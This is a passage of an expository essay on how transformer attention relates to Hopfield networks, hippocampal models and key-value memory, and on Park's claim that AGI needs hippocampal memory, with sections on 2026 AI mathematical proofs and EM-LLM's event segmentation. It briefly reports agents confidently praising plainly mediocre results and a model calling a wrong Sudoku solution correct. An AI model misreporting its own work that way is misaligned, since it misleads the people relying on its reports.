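In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (2014), Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio suspected that the single vector was the bottleneck. Their system kept a vector for every source word. Before producing each word of the translation, it scored all the source vectors for relevance, turned the scores into weights with a softmax, and took the weighted average. They described this as a soft version of alignment, which matches words in one language to words in the other. To translate "the man" into French, for instance,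 the system needs information from "man" to choose "l'" over "le" or "la".

They tested it on English-to-French translation with BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Among systems trained on sentences of up to 50 words, the score was 17.8 without the mechanism and 26.8 with it. A system with the mechanism that was trained only on sentences of up to 30 words scored 21.5, still higher than the old design trained on sentences of up to 50. These results support the view that the old design had a bottleneck.

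Bahdanau and colleagues set out the formula first and only then use the word "attention", as an intuitive description of it. They cite no psychological research on attention, and the closest precedent they discuss is a network for generating handwriting.

Vaswani and colleagues then removed the recurrent networks and kept the attention. Their three reasons were all computational: attention needed less computation per layer for typical sentences, could process all the words in parallel, and connected distant words in one step instead of many. In an interview with Middlebrooks (2024), *How Anthony Zador thinks neuroscience can help improve AI*, even Anthony Zador, who helped propose the embodied Turing test, attributes the transformer's success to its fit with graphics processors.

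Accounts differ somewhat on what this history shows. Lindsay thinks the spirit of attention in machine learning is "certainly inspired by psychology", though the details are not. *The promise of NeuroAI* says the translation researchers took nothing from neuroscience. Neuroscientists published an attention-like network in 1998, as a model of how conspicuous things catch the eye, but machine learning researchers mostly ignored it.

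The published reasoning supports the essay's view, at least about the mechanism. The everyday idea of concentrating on one part of a sentence may well have helped, but people can have that idea without a psychology experiment.

### Attention as recall from memory

The link to memory is much stronger. A Hopfield network, which the physicist John Hopfield introduced in 1982, is a model of associative memory. It stores patterns of activity and can recover a whole pattern from part of it, which is called pattern completion. The network has an "energy", a number that is low near stored patterns. Each update lowers the energy, much as a ball rolls into the nearest dip. With 1,000 units, the original version can store only about 138 random patterns, and it recalls them with small errors.

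Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, designed a version for patterns made of continuous numbers. Its capacity grows exponentially with the number of units. If the columns of X are the stored patterns and ξ is the current state, the update is

new ξ = X softmax(β Xᵀξ),

where β controls how strongly the best match dominates.

Suppose the network has stored A = (1, 1, −1, −1) and B = (−1, 1, 1, −1), and receives the first half of A with the rest blank, (1, 1, 0, 0). The dot product of this cue with A is 2, and with B it is 0. With β = 1, the softmax weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the new state is

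0.88 A + 0.12 B = (0.76, 1, −0.76, −1).

The missing half has returned with the right signs. With β = 4, the result is within 0.001 of A.

This is the attention formula in different notation. The current state is the query, the stored patterns are the keys, and β is 1/√d. One more matrix multiplication converts the retrieved pattern into values. An attention head therefore performs one update step of a modern Hopfield network.

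Ramsauer and colleagues prove that a single step is enough to retrieve a pattern that differs clearly from the others. When several patterns are similar, the network retrieves an average of them. In trained transformers, they found that heads in the early layers mostly averaged over everything, while heads in later layers averaged over smaller groups, so many heads blend information from several tokens instead of recalling one item. The "memories" are just the tokens in the context window, so the equivalence does not show whether language models have explicit memory in Park's sense.

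### The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine

The other link is to a model of the hippocampus and entorhinal cortex that Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020) developed in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine* to explain how animals apply what they know about one place to another. The model is named after Edward Tolman, who proposed the cognitive map, and Howard Eichenbaum, who studied how the hippocampus links items in memory.

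The model moves through a simulated set of places, receives one object at each, and has to predict the next object. Suppose it starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig, and then goes west. Although it has never taken that last step, the next object must be the cat, because north, east, south and west make a closed square. This rule holds in any two-dimensional space, so a model that has learned it can use it in a new place with new objects. Family relationships follow similar rules. Someone who learns that Emily is Bob's daughter can immediately work out how she is related to the rest of Bob's family.

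The model keeps the structure of the space separate from its contents, and works as follows:

1. **It updates its location.** A vector g represents where the model is. After an action a, such as a step north, the new location is σ(gWₐ), where Wₐ is a matrix learned for that action and σ is a simple non-linear function. This is path integration, extended to any structure with consistent rules. In a family, "uncle" must change g in the same way as "father" followed by "brother".
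2. **It binds the location to an object.** A vector x represents the object. The model multiplies every entry of x by every entry of g to get a combined code, p. If x = (1, 0) and g = (2, 3), then p = (2, 3, 0, 0).
3. **It stores the combination.** Units in p that are active together strengthen their connections, a rule called Hebbian learning. In symbols, the model adds pᵀp to a matrix of connections, M. One visit is enough.
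4. **It predicts.** After the next action, the model computes the new g and uses it as a cue, with the object left open. Pattern completion in M brings back the full combination, and the model reads off the object.
5. **It corrects itself.** Errors in path integration build up, so the model also uses the object it actually meets as a cue, retrieves the locations where it met that object before, and adjusts g.

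The model learns at two speeds. The matrices Wₐ change slowly, by backpropagation over many environments, and come to store the rules common to all of them. M changes at every step and records what is at each location in one environment. In a new environment, the model keeps Wₐ and builds a new M.

Whittington and colleagues identify g with the medial entorhinal cortex, where grid cells are found; x with the lateral entorhinal cortex; and p with the hippocampus. After training, many units in g and p responded like grid cells and place cells. The model also handled non-spatial problems. For example, it correctly identified Fran as Bob's niece, given that Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother.

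### The machine rewritten as a transformer

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that the prediction step is a form of attention. M is the sum of pᵀp over all past moments. If q is the cue, one step of retrieval without the non-linear function is

qM = Σ (q · pₜ) pₜ,

where t runs over those moments. Each memory counts in proportion to how well it matches the cue, as in attention without the softmax. Because each p is a product of a location and an object, the formula for the retrieved object simplifies to

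retrieved x = α Σ (g · gₜ) xₜ,

provided that certain extra weightings are constant, as Whittington and colleagues expect them to be after learning. Here g is the current location and α is that constant. The current location serves as the query, past locations as the keys, and the objects found there as the values.

They then built a transformer on this plan. It computes queries and keys from the positional encoding alone and values from the objects alone. It also replaces the usual positional encoding with one that each action updates through a learned matrix, like g in the original model. This transformer learned from far fewer examples than the original model, although Whittington and colleagues caution that they had not optimised the original model's code. Its positional encodings came to resemble grid cells.

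The result establishes that a transformer of this kind and a leading model of the hippocampus perform the same computation, retrieving contents by comparing a cue with stored addresses. In Marr's terms, they match at the algorithmic level. The match extends to the real hippocampus only as far as the model is right.

Both equivalences came after the transformer, and Whittington and colleagues note that its designers developed it without the brain in mind. The equivalences therefore don't show that engineers copied the brain.

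It also does not show that ordinary language models update their position by movement. The encoding in the 2017 transformer depends only on a token's place in the sequence, so the tenth token gets the same code whatever the first nine were. In the modified transformer, the tenth token's code depends on the actions taken so far, and two different routes to the same place should lead to the same code. Later researchers have built this kind of path integration into other transformers, but it is an addition to the standard design.

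The equivalences also do not tie attention to the hippocampus in particular. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) compares transformers to the hippocampus because both bind scattered elements and retrieve context from partial cues, but it describes the analogy as functional, not anatomical. Whittington and colleagues point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still speak and understand language. If the brain uses something like attention for language, it probably does so in the cortex. *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1* (2026) conjectures that the cortex's language areas have a transformer-like organisation, but does not test this.

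### Can neurons multiply two patterns of activity?

A physical objection to all this is that attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which are patterns of activity the network has only just computed. Most neural networks instead multiply a vector of activity by a matrix of weights, which correspond to the strengths of synapses. According to the essay in The Transmitter, multiplying two patterns of activity is awkward for neurons at best.

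*Key-value memory in the brain* (Gershman, Fiete and Irie, 2025) describes how to get around this by storing the keys and values in synapses. When a key k and a value v are active together, Hebbian learning adds kᵀv to a matrix of synaptic strengths, M. A later query passes through M like any other activity.

For example, let the key (1, 0) go with the value (2, 3), and the key (0, 1) with the value (5, 1). The two rows of M are then (2, 3) and (5, 1). The query (1, 0) returns (2, 3) exactly. A slightly noisy query, (0.9, 0.1), returns

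0.9 × (2, 3) + 0.1 × (5, 1) = (2.3, 2.8),

which is still close to the right value. The result is the same as comparing the query with each key and taking a weighted sum of the values, but the neurons never have to multiply two patterns of activity at the moment of recall.

This gives attention without the softmax, a form some AI systems already use. Adding the softmax requires an extra mechanism. One proposal uses a layer of "memory neurons" that compete with one another, but it needs a separate neuron for every memory. Another uses astrocytes, cells that surround synapses and can influence them. The brain would also need a way to learn which features make good keys and values. So the objection is right that neurons cannot run the formula as a chip does, but they could plausibly reach a similar result another way.

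Gershman and colleagues go further and suggest that the brain has such a memory, with keys in the hippocampus and values in the neocortex. They compare it to a book, where the index helps a reader find a subject but the information is in the text. Keeping keys separate from values allows the keys to be as distinct as possible while the values preserve the content.

Some of the evidence comes from rats that had received shocks in one enclosure. A day later the rats froze only there, but after a week they also froze in a different enclosure. Briefly returning them to the original enclosure made the fear specific again, except in rats with hippocampal damage. This fits the idea that the hippocampus holds the keys to particular memories. It fits equally well with an older theory in which the hippocampus is an index to the cortex, so it isn't specific evidence for the mathematics of attention.

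People can often judge whether they know the answer to a question faster than they can produce it. A key-value memory explains this because a query can match a key before the value is retrieved. Such judgements are harder to explain in a model that recognises things by comparing a cue directly with stored content.

Gershman and colleagues call these connections speculative. For instance, their theory implies that when the hippocampus makes the codes for two similar memories more distinct, the change should be reversible, but nobody had tested this when they wrote. Researchers are still looking for a mechanism. *Pyramidal Columns Acting as Attention Heads* (2026) investigates whether columns of cortical neurons could perform the function of an attention head by different physical means. If experiments find such a mechanism, engineers will have arrived at one of the brain's methods without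 copying it.

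## Whether general intelligence requires hippocampal memory

Gershman and colleagues offer their account of hippocampal memory as a theory of the brain. Park goes further and argues that AGI needs hippocampal memory, because language models learn only implicitly, while planning, metacognition and logical reasoning depend on explicit memory. Park calls explicit memory "the" cornerstone for AGI in the paper and "a" cornerstone of human-level AI in the conference's listing, but claims in both that it is necessary. DeKraker, Eichert and colleagues make a similar claim in the subtitle of *Towards AGI* (2024), where they call the hippocampus "something you need". The phrase plays on *Attention Is All You Need* and suggests that the hippocampus is necessary but not sufficient.

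### Do language models have only implicit memory?

Park locates habit learning mainly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex. When an action turns out better or worse than expected, a dopamine signal slightly changes the link between the situation and the action. After enough repetition, a driver brakes at a red light without recalling any particular driving lesson.

Language models resemble this in several ways, according to Park. Training changes their weights gradually in response to errors, many units take part in each response, and a prompt leads to the next word automatically. The hippocampus, by contrast, can store an event after one exposure, using few cells, whether or not the brain predicted it.

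These similarities concern how training changes the weights, so they do not establish what the trained network can do. The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine also learned its rules by slow, error-driven training, yet it stored each object after a single visit. A language model can likewise use new information in its context window after one mention, but Park counts the window as working memory, so this ability does not change the conclusion.

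Park also points out that a model trained on "A is B" often cannot answer a question that requires "B is A", and that a model that knows two linked facts often cannot combine them. Park concludes that models store facts as one-way associations, more like habits than like human knowledge. This is a real weakness of facts stored in the weights, but a model can usually reverse the same statement when it is in the context window.

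Other examples come from ChatGPT-5, a 2025 model. It added up 108 ones and got 120, although it added half as many correctly. When told to swap the letters "a" and "e" in its writing, it changed some words and missed others. It also gave a wrong solution to a Sudoku and described it as correct. Park argues that a system which fails at one problem while solving a similar one is not really applying the rule. But uneven performance is weak evidence that a system lacks the rule, because people who understand addition also lose their place in a long row of ones, and most would make mistakes if they tried to swap two letters as they wrote.

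### How the hippocampus stores an event

Park's proposed memory module starts from sparse coding, in which each event activates only a few units. Suppose there are 1,000 units. If two unrelated events each activate 500 units at random, they will share about 250, or half of each code. If each event activates only 20, the expected overlap is

20 × 20 ÷ 1,000 = 0.4 units.

Storing one event then does little damage to the other.

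Similar events are harder to keep apart, because similar inputs tend to activate the same units. Pattern separation means giving two inputs codes that are less alike than the inputs themselves. Two lunches in the same café might be 90% alike as experiences but have codes that share only 10% of their units. Park attributes pattern separation to the dentate gyrus, where strong inhibition silences all but a tiny fraction of cells.

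Pattern completion does the opposite during recall. In Park's example, the word "summer" activates a few cells in CA3, and their connections bring back memories of the beach, the sand and the sound of the waves. These connections can strengthen after only a few stimulations, so one experience may be enough to form a memory.

### Park's eight requirements

Park turns these properties into a specification. The module receives a dense vector E, in which most entries are non-zero, and converts it into a sparse code S. Its memory M has two parts: A, which holds the strengths of the links between units, and P, which holds a dense vector for each unit. The module uses P to turn a sparse code back into a dense vector that the rest of the network can use.

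| Requirement | What the module must do |
|---|---|
| Sparse indexing | Represent E by a code S with few active units, from which P can rebuild the original: PᵀS ≈ E |
| Error-independent update | Store an item without relying on a prediction error |
| Associative construction | Strengthen the links in A between units that are active together |
| Pattern separation | Make codes less alike than the inputs: sim(S₁, S₂) < sim(E₁, E₂) |
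| Pattern completion | Recover the full code, and then the original vector, from a part |
| Dynamicity | Keep changing during use: Mₜ₊₁ = Mₜ + ΔMₜ |
| High and instant plasticity | Recall an item at the very next step after one exposure |
| Adaptive forgetting | Weaken links between active and inactive units when storing something new |

The requirement about errors allows surprise to influence what the module stores, but it rules out learning driven mainly by an error signal, as in gradient descent. It therefore excludes Titans.

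Here is one completion worked by hand. Suppose the module stores an event as units {2, 5, 9}. It adds 1 to every link among these three units, including each unit's link to itself. Later it receives the cue {2, 5}. Each unit's score is the sum of its links to the units in the cue:

- unit 2: 1 + 1 = 2
- unit 5: 1 + 1 = 2
- unit 9: 1 + 1 = 2
- every other unit: 0

If the module keeps units that score at least 2, it recovers {2, 5, 9}. It then adds these units' dense vectors. If the vectors are (1, 0) for unit 2, (1, 1) for unit 5 and (1, 0) for unit 9, the sum is (3, 1), the original vector. The cue alone would have given (2, 1).

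Suppose the module then stores another event, {2, 6, 7}. This strengthens the links among those units, while the forgetting rule weakens the links from unit 2 to units 5 and 9, say from 1 to 0.8. With the cue {2, 5}, unit 2 scores 2.8, units 5 and 9 score 1.8, and units 6 and 7 score 1, so the three highest scores still give the first event. With only unit 2 as the cue, units 6 and 7 score 1 and units 5 and 9 score 0.8, so the module recalls the newer event. If the second event had been {2, 5, 7}, the cue {2, 5} would have matched both events and given no good basis for choosing between units 9 and 7, which is the problem pattern separation is meant to prevent.

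A computer can easily do all of this arithmetic. The hard part is choosing sparse codes for unforeseen experiences, and Park doubts that anyone will meet all eight requirements at once.

Some language models save memory by compressing everything they have read into a state of fixed size, so later facts can overwrite earlier ones. In *A Hippocampus for Linear Attention*, Cui (2026) adds to such a model a limited store, based on the hippocampus, that keeps selected items exactly. The store is useful in this kind of model, but it is not the only remedy for overwriting. An ordinary transformer avoids the problem by keeping a separate key and value for every token in its window.

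### People with hippocampal damage

Park's main evidence that higher thought needs this circuit comes from people who have lost it. The best known is H.M., who could no longer form lasting memories of new events after surgeons removed much of his hippocampus on both sides in 1953 to treat epilepsy. According to Park, animal experiments and cases like H.M.'s show that losing the hippocampus impairs goal-directed behaviour and the ability to imagine the future.

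Experiments that use light to control neurons add more precise evidence. Animals had trouble recalling both recent and old memories when researchers silenced the CA1 region. By activating specific cells in the dentate gyrus, researchers could bring back a memory of a place and even create a false one. These results are good evidence that the circuit causes recall, but they provide much less evidence about logic or planning.

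These abilities are more clearly separate in another patient, K.C. A motorcycle accident in 1981 destroyed nearly all of his hippocampus and damaged other parts of his brain. *Memory as Social Glue* reports that he could neither relive events from his own life nor imagine new ones, which fits Park's claim about mental simulation. But K.C.'s general intelligence, language, working memory and executive function (the control of attention and behaviour needed to reach a goal) were intact, although Park says executive function depends heavily on explicit memory.

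K.C. and H.M. both grew up with a working hippocampus. It could have been essential for building their knowledge and reasoning, even if they could later manage without it. Children whose hippocampus is damaged early in life are therefore a better test.

Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described three such patients in 1997. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* gives the ages of injury as birth, four and nine, although *Slowly learned but not forgotten* says two of the injuries happened at birth. All three had severe trouble remembering events but reached normal levels of intelligence, literacy and general knowledge.

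Jon is one of the best-studied people with this condition, known as developmental amnesia. He lost about half the volume of the hippocampus on each side after a lack of oxygen around birth. He attended an ordinary school until he was 18. *Impaired spatial and non-spatial configural learning in patients with hippocampal pathology* reports that he has a verbal IQ of 108 and normal results on language and executive tests, but very poor recall. In *Semantic memory in developmental amnesia*, Elward and Vargha-Khadem (2018) describe the puzzle that such patients forget the events of their lives but acquire general knowledge that holds across those events.

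One objection is that the 1997 patients learned facts with the part of the hippocampus that survived. Their hippocampal volume was 39% to 57% below normal. *Semantic Memory and the Hippocampus* cites an estimate that a loss of about 40% may mean that nearly all the neurons are gone. On that estimate, the surviving tissue probably contributed little. But volume is an indirect measure of working neurons, and the same review defends a close link between the hippocampus and factual knowledge.

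Other evidence does link the hippocampus to factual knowledge. According to *Semantic Processing Impairment in Patients with Temporal Lobe Epilepsy*, hippocampal damage in adulthood can impair memory for both facts and events, and the hippocampus is active when healthy people retrieve several kinds of knowledge. The findings could be reconciled if the hippocampus normally helps people learn facts quickly, but a child without it can learn them more slowly by other means. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes a case that fits this explanation, in which a person with childhood amnesia took a long time to learn new information but retained it.

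These patients create a problem for Park's argument. Park says logical reasoning relies on semantic memory, the part of explicit memory that holds facts and concepts, but also cites the 1997 patients as evidence that semantic memory can survive hippocampal damage. If both claims are right, the hippocampus is not necessary for reasoning even in people. Park could say that AGI needs some kind of semantic memory, with or without a hippocampus. That is more plausible, but it gives engineers much less reason to copy the hippocampal circuit.

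Evidence from daily life supports Park better than intelligence tests do. Children with developmental amnesia lose their belongings, get lost in familiar places and cannot give a reliable account of their day. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that they cannot become as independent as their peers and rely heavily on relatives and teachers. A person can evidently reason well in a test and still be unable to manage a long series of connected tasks alone. This is a serious concern if AGI has to do a job for a year.

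### From people to machines

Even if every person needed a hippocampus to reason, a machine might not. A lesion can show what a normally developed brain needs, but not whether a system built differently needs the same part. Similarly, removing the clutch from an ordinary petrol car stops it from driving properly, but most electric cars have no clutch.

Park tries to close this gap with substrate independence, the principle that mental abilities depend on the computations a system performs and not on its material. Park cites as evidence robots and artificial agents that behave somewhat like worms or flies when researchers give them the animals' wiring diagrams. These experiments show that copying biology can work, but they don't show that it is the only way.

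Park also proposes a reason why explicit memory evolved. An animal cannot eat a poisonous fruit hundreds of times to learn that it causes illness. It has to remember one bad experience, apply the lesson to similar fruit, and imagine the result before eating again. This is a good reason for animals to have fast memory, but, as Park acknowledges, it applies much less to a machine that can practise millions of times in a simulation. The argument is strongest when a machine also gets only one attempt.

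### The mathematical proofs of 2026

Park's boldest claim about machines is that solving high-level logical problems by statistical habit alone would be "nearly impossible", because a simple principle can appear in endlessly many forms. The principle of multiplication is short, for example, but nobody can train on every multiplication problem.

AI systems then proved some of the most famous open conjectures in mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid motion can break down, or develop a singularity, in finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours.

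In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies the proof after several independent programs checked it.

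Alpöge made an important contribution by combining two ideas in a simplified setting and guiding Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem, according to his letter quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Claude then went far beyond him. Alpöge's example is an older argument for a related problem, which uses a property called multiplicity that has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers. Claude proposed imitating it with a chain of operations called theta lifts. The chain would have √X links for a sum of length X, so a sum of length 10,000 would need 100. Alpöge expected this to astonish other mathematicians.

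An earlier result needed less mathematical guidance. The Riemann hypothesis says that all the relevant zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on one line, and mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude had raised that lower bound to 67.2%. A staff member who was not a mathematician had asked it to attempt the full hypothesis, and the human input was mostly encouragement. After its first 650 ideas failed, Claude was told to try again. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, and they ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work.

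Park's paper came out before these proofs, but it already attributed earlier AI successes in mathematics to scale and backpropagation. A model trains on more text than a person could read in a lifetime, and it learns by backpropagation, which Park thinks is too demanding for any brain to run. On this view, language models are still implicit learners, but they have taken implicit learning much further than any animal could. That may well be true, but it implies that the limits of implicit memory in people are weak evidence of its limits in machines.

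Park also argues that models do well on familiar types of problem, and that developers can make a new type familiar by adding it to the training data. Nobody could have trained Claude on a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because none existed. The techniques in the proof were familiar, and the August result explicitly combined earlier papers, but human mathematicians also build proofs from known techniques. If "familiar" includes every new combination of old ideas, it no longer marks a limit on what statistical learning can achieve.

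Mathematics is easy to verify, which helps a model because it can propose many ideas and have a checker reject the bad ones. The most persuasive reply is that the model therefore needs less understanding of its own. But most of the achievement is in proposing steps good enough for a manageable search to succeed. If a proof has 100 steps, with ten plausible choices at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ candidates, far too many to try at random.

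AI systems found these proofs without the module that Park proposes, so they can do complex logical reasoning without it. If language models are purely implicit learners, such reasoning does not require explicit memory. If it does require explicit memory, these systems already had something that served the purpose.

The argument about verification still matters for other kinds of work. Anthropic has found that agents tend to praise their own results confidently even when the quality is plainly mediocre, especially in subjective tasks. This fits Park's view that models lack metacognition. Models can also misjudge what AI is able to do. Mowshowitz reports that Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within a 40-day window at 0.05%. Human forecasters also did badly, and a week before the announcement their forecast was still 2035.

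### Notes and files as explicit memory

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was almost certainly too long for any single context window. Agents get around this limit by writing notes, which might already count as explicit memory.

*Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes how Claude spent several days writing a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Claude kept a file, which Mishra-Sharma calls the agent's "portable long-term memory", of its current status, completed tasks, accuracy measurements and failed approaches. One sample entry records a numerical method that could not handle the equations and the method that replaced it. Without a record of failures, later sessions repeat them. The finished program agreed with an established one to within 1% on its main outputs, but it was not reliable enough for general use.

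Anthropic describes compaction, which shortens a long conversation so that the agent can continue, and a memory tool, which keeps information between sessions. Developers can also clear the context window and start again from a handoff file, but this works only if the file contains everything the next session needs. The survey *The AI Hippocampus* sorts the memory of AI systems into implicit, explicit and agentic kinds, so some researchers already use the term "explicit memory" for existing methods.

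Park disagrees, and gives four reasons for thinking that retrieval falls short:

- **Stored text is static.** The system piles up documents without reinterpreting them or connecting them, and has trouble finding outdated ones to correct.
- **It works through text.** A device that sees and hears all day would have to turn everything into words, which would take too much computation.
- **The system must decide at once what to keep.** The hippocampus, in Park's account, first stores a great deal and later works out what was important.
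- **The model does not know what is in the store.** It can use a document only after the document enters the context window, so it cannot tell what it knows.

The complaint about static text applies to simple document search, but not to an agent that edits its notes. In Mishra-Sharma's project, Claude could revise its own instructions as it solved problems. Saving a full transcript also takes few resources, so a computer can store everything first and another program can sort through it later. Mishra-Sharma recommends saving a version of the work after every meaningful step, which preserves details that may matter later.

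The complaint about text is mostly that it uses too many computing resources. This is a serious problem for a robot or a phone, but an engineer could store images or vectors instead of words, and the resources needed may fall. Park does not stress a related problem, which is that much of what people learn from experience is hard to put into words, and an agent that reads a note about a skill has not practised it.

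Park's last reason is the hardest to answer. People often sense that they know something before they can recall it, but an agent has no such sense about a file it has not opened. A list of the files' contents in the context window would help, but only with what the list mentions. The agent could also search its files whenever it is unsure, but it would have to recognise that it is unsure.

Notes meet several of Park's requirements when judged by what they do. An agent can write a note after one experience, without a prediction error, and use it immediately. Searching for a few words can retrieve the whole note. The agent can also link notes and delete old ones. Notes lack sparse codes and links that strengthen automatically, but those are features of how the hippocampus works. To show that AGI needs them, Park would have to find a task that a well-designed set of notes cannot support.

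Long projects are the most likely place to find a task that requires hippocampal memory. Park's examples are writing a coherent book of 1,000 pages and dividing a year's work into daily tasks. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a former hippocampus researcher, also finds current methods unsatisfying. Penfield's *The Man Who Studied the Hippocampus Is Telling You What's Missing* quotes him comparing putting everything in the context window to "duct tape". His criticism is a reason to look for better memory, and a hippocampal module is one candidate.

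### Tests that could settle the argument

Park accepts that experiments must decide whether language models have explicit memory, but thinks that passing an ordinary test is weak evidence of it, because developers collect reports of failures and train later models on similar problems. A failure is more informative because it can show that a model is not applying a rule it seems to know.

Park therefore proposes training a model without any multiplication problems, teaching it addition and the definition of multiplication, and then asking it to multiply. To work out 17 × 6, the model would have to infer from the definition that it could add six 17s to get 102. Park would accept success as strong evidence of explicit memory. This is a good test because Park has said in advance what result would count against the claim that such models are only implicit learners. It would be expensive, since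 researchers would have to remove every worked multiplication from the training text and train a model from scratch.

The other test asks a model to keep track of something that changes rapidly over a long period, such as which of many boxes holds a key after hundreds of swaps. The model is not allowed to write down the current position, because Park thinks this would turn the task into a chain of automatic steps. Park says implicit memory cannot do the task, and calls success an indirect sign of explicit memory.

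Simple versions of the task don't seem to require hippocampal memory. A light switch flipped 1,001 times ends up in the correct position, although it has no memory of any flip. A small recurrent network could similarly track the key by updating its record of the key's position after each swap. Most people would also fail the task without pen and paper, even though they have a hippocampus.

Neither test would show that AGI needs the module Park describes. Researchers could test that more directly by giving the same language model either a hippocampal module or the best available note-taking system, then comparing the two versions on projects lasting months. Park also leaves open whether a module would be enough. It would index the language model's representations, so its value depends on whether the model's own reasoning is explicit, which Park considers an unanswered question.

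## Dividing experience into episodes

Experience arrives as a continuous stream, but any memory for events has to store it in units. This applies both to the module Park proposes and to the notes an agent writes, whether or not those notes count as explicit memory. If a system divides the stream in the wrong places, a later search may return only half of an event, or return it surrounded by unrelated material. Psychologists have a theory of where people divide experience, and several groups of engineers have built versions of it into AI systems.

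### Event segmentation theory

Event segmentation theory, which the psychologist Jeffrey Zacks and colleagues set out in 2007, holds that people constantly predict what will happen next. While someone washes the dishes, each movement follows predictably from the last. When the phone rings, the predictions fail, and this jump in prediction error marks the start of a new event. The person then forms a new mental model, of a phone call, which stays fairly stable until the next jump. *Memory Matters More* (2026) lists changes of scene or goal as typical triggers, and *Graceful forgetting* (2025) notes that walking through a doorway can be enough.

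*Human-like Episodic Memory for Infinite Context LLMs* (Fountas, Benfeghoul and colleagues, 2024) cites behavioural evidence from a 2023 study by Kumar and colleagues. The study found a strong correlation between people's judgements of where events began in three podcasts and a language model's prediction errors on the transcripts. The model's errors are only a stand-in for the listeners' own, which nobody can measure directly.

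The review *The Metastable Mind* (2026) reports brain imaging evidence that hippocampal activity rises at event boundaries, such as a change of shot in a film, and that larger rises go with better memory. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores an event when it ends. Another is that boundaries are memorable because something interesting tends to happen there.

### How EM-LLM finds events

Fountas and colleagues built the theory into EM-LLM, a memory system that works with existing language models without further training. When a text is too long for the context window, EM-LLM keeps the most recent tokens in the window and moves older ones to an external store. The store holds the keys and values that attention has already computed for those tokens, not the words themselves.

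EM-LLM first looks for surprising tokens. A token's surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. This is the same quantity as the training loss, but EM-LLM uses it only to place boundaries and leaves the weights alone. A token becomes a possible boundary if its surprise exceeds a threshold,

T = μ + γσ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of surprise over a moving window of tokens, and γ controls the sensitivity. The moving window lets the threshold adapt, so a technical passage full of rare words does not get a boundary at every one of them.

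Suppose the model gives four successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.4, 0.01 and 0.6. Their surprises are about 0.7, 0.9, 4.6 and 0.5. If these four make up the whole window, the mean and the standard deviation are both about 1.7. With γ = 1, the threshold is

1.7 + 1.7 = 3.4,

so only the third token exceeds it, and a new event starts there.

In one experiment, Fountas and colleagues set γ to 0.001, which puts the threshold almost exactly at the running average. Many tokens in ordinary text are more surprising than average, so some of the resulting "events" could be only a few words long.

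EM-LLM can then refine the boundaries. A surprising word may come slightly after the subject has changed, so the program checks earlier positions, back to the previous boundary, for a better place to cut. It measures how similar two tokens are by the dot product of their keys. For example, suppose surprise puts a boundary just before the fourth of four tokens. Tokens 1 and 2 have a similarity of 0.9, as do tokens 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.1. The boundary separates token 4 from the other three, so the total similarity across it is

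0.1 + 0.1 + 0.9 = 1.1.

Moving the boundary one token earlier separates the first pair from the second, and the total falls to 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. EM-LLM's actual measures are more complex. Modularity, which gave the best results, compares the similarity within each group with the similarity expected by chance.

To retrieve events, EM-LLM compares the current query with a few representative tokens from each stored event and fetches the best matches. It can also fetch the events next to them, so if event 12 matches, it may fetch events 11 and 13 too. This imitates human recall, since people who remember one item from a list often next recall a nearby item, especially one that came after it. Each layer of the network searches separately, so different layers can use different events.

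### What surprise-based boundaries added

The most useful comparison is with InfLLM, an earlier system that also stores keys and values outside the window but divides them into equal-sized blocks. Fountas and colleagues tested both systems with five small language models on LongBench, whose tasks include answering questions about long documents, summarising them and completing code.

With surprise-based boundaries alone, EM-LLM's average score was higher than InfLLM's for all five models, but only by 0.2 to 1.5 points out of 100. The largest gain was with Mistral, from 41.9 to 43.4. Most of it came from one of the 15 tasks, finding the right passage in a long text, where the score rose from 64 to 83. Without that task, Mistral's average gain was about 0.2 points. Adding both refinement and neighbouring events raised Mistral's average by another 0.4 points but slightly lowered Llama 3.1's.

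The results were less consistent on ∞-Bench, which uses longer texts. Surprise-based boundaries did better than equal blocks with Llama 3.1 (66.7 against 64.0) but worse with Mistral and Llama 3. Fountas and colleagues report improvements of up to 40% on individual tasks, but the largest was a rise from 7.5 to 10.5 points with a model that could hardly do the task.

The much larger advantage that EM-LLM seemed to have over giving the model the full text probably reflects the way the full-context version was tested. With Llama 3.1, EM-LLM scored 51.6 on LongBench and the full-context version 39.3, but the difference comes from four tasks on which the full-context version did extremely badly. On the other 11, full context was ahead by about one point. On one of the four, classifying questions, the full-context version scored 4.5. *SABlock* (2025) reports 69.5 for the same model on the same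 task with its full context, and similarly high scores on the other three. The two studies probably used different prompts, since SABlock's scores for answering questions are lower, but the model could evidently do these four tasks with the full text.

Ordinary retrieval, which fetched five chunks of 300 words, scored 36.4. On the same 11 tasks, EM-LLM's lead over it shrinks to about four points, and that lead again comes mostly from finding passages. On multiple-choice questions about novels, EM-LLM scored 44.5, below full context at 58.1 and retrieval at 64.2.

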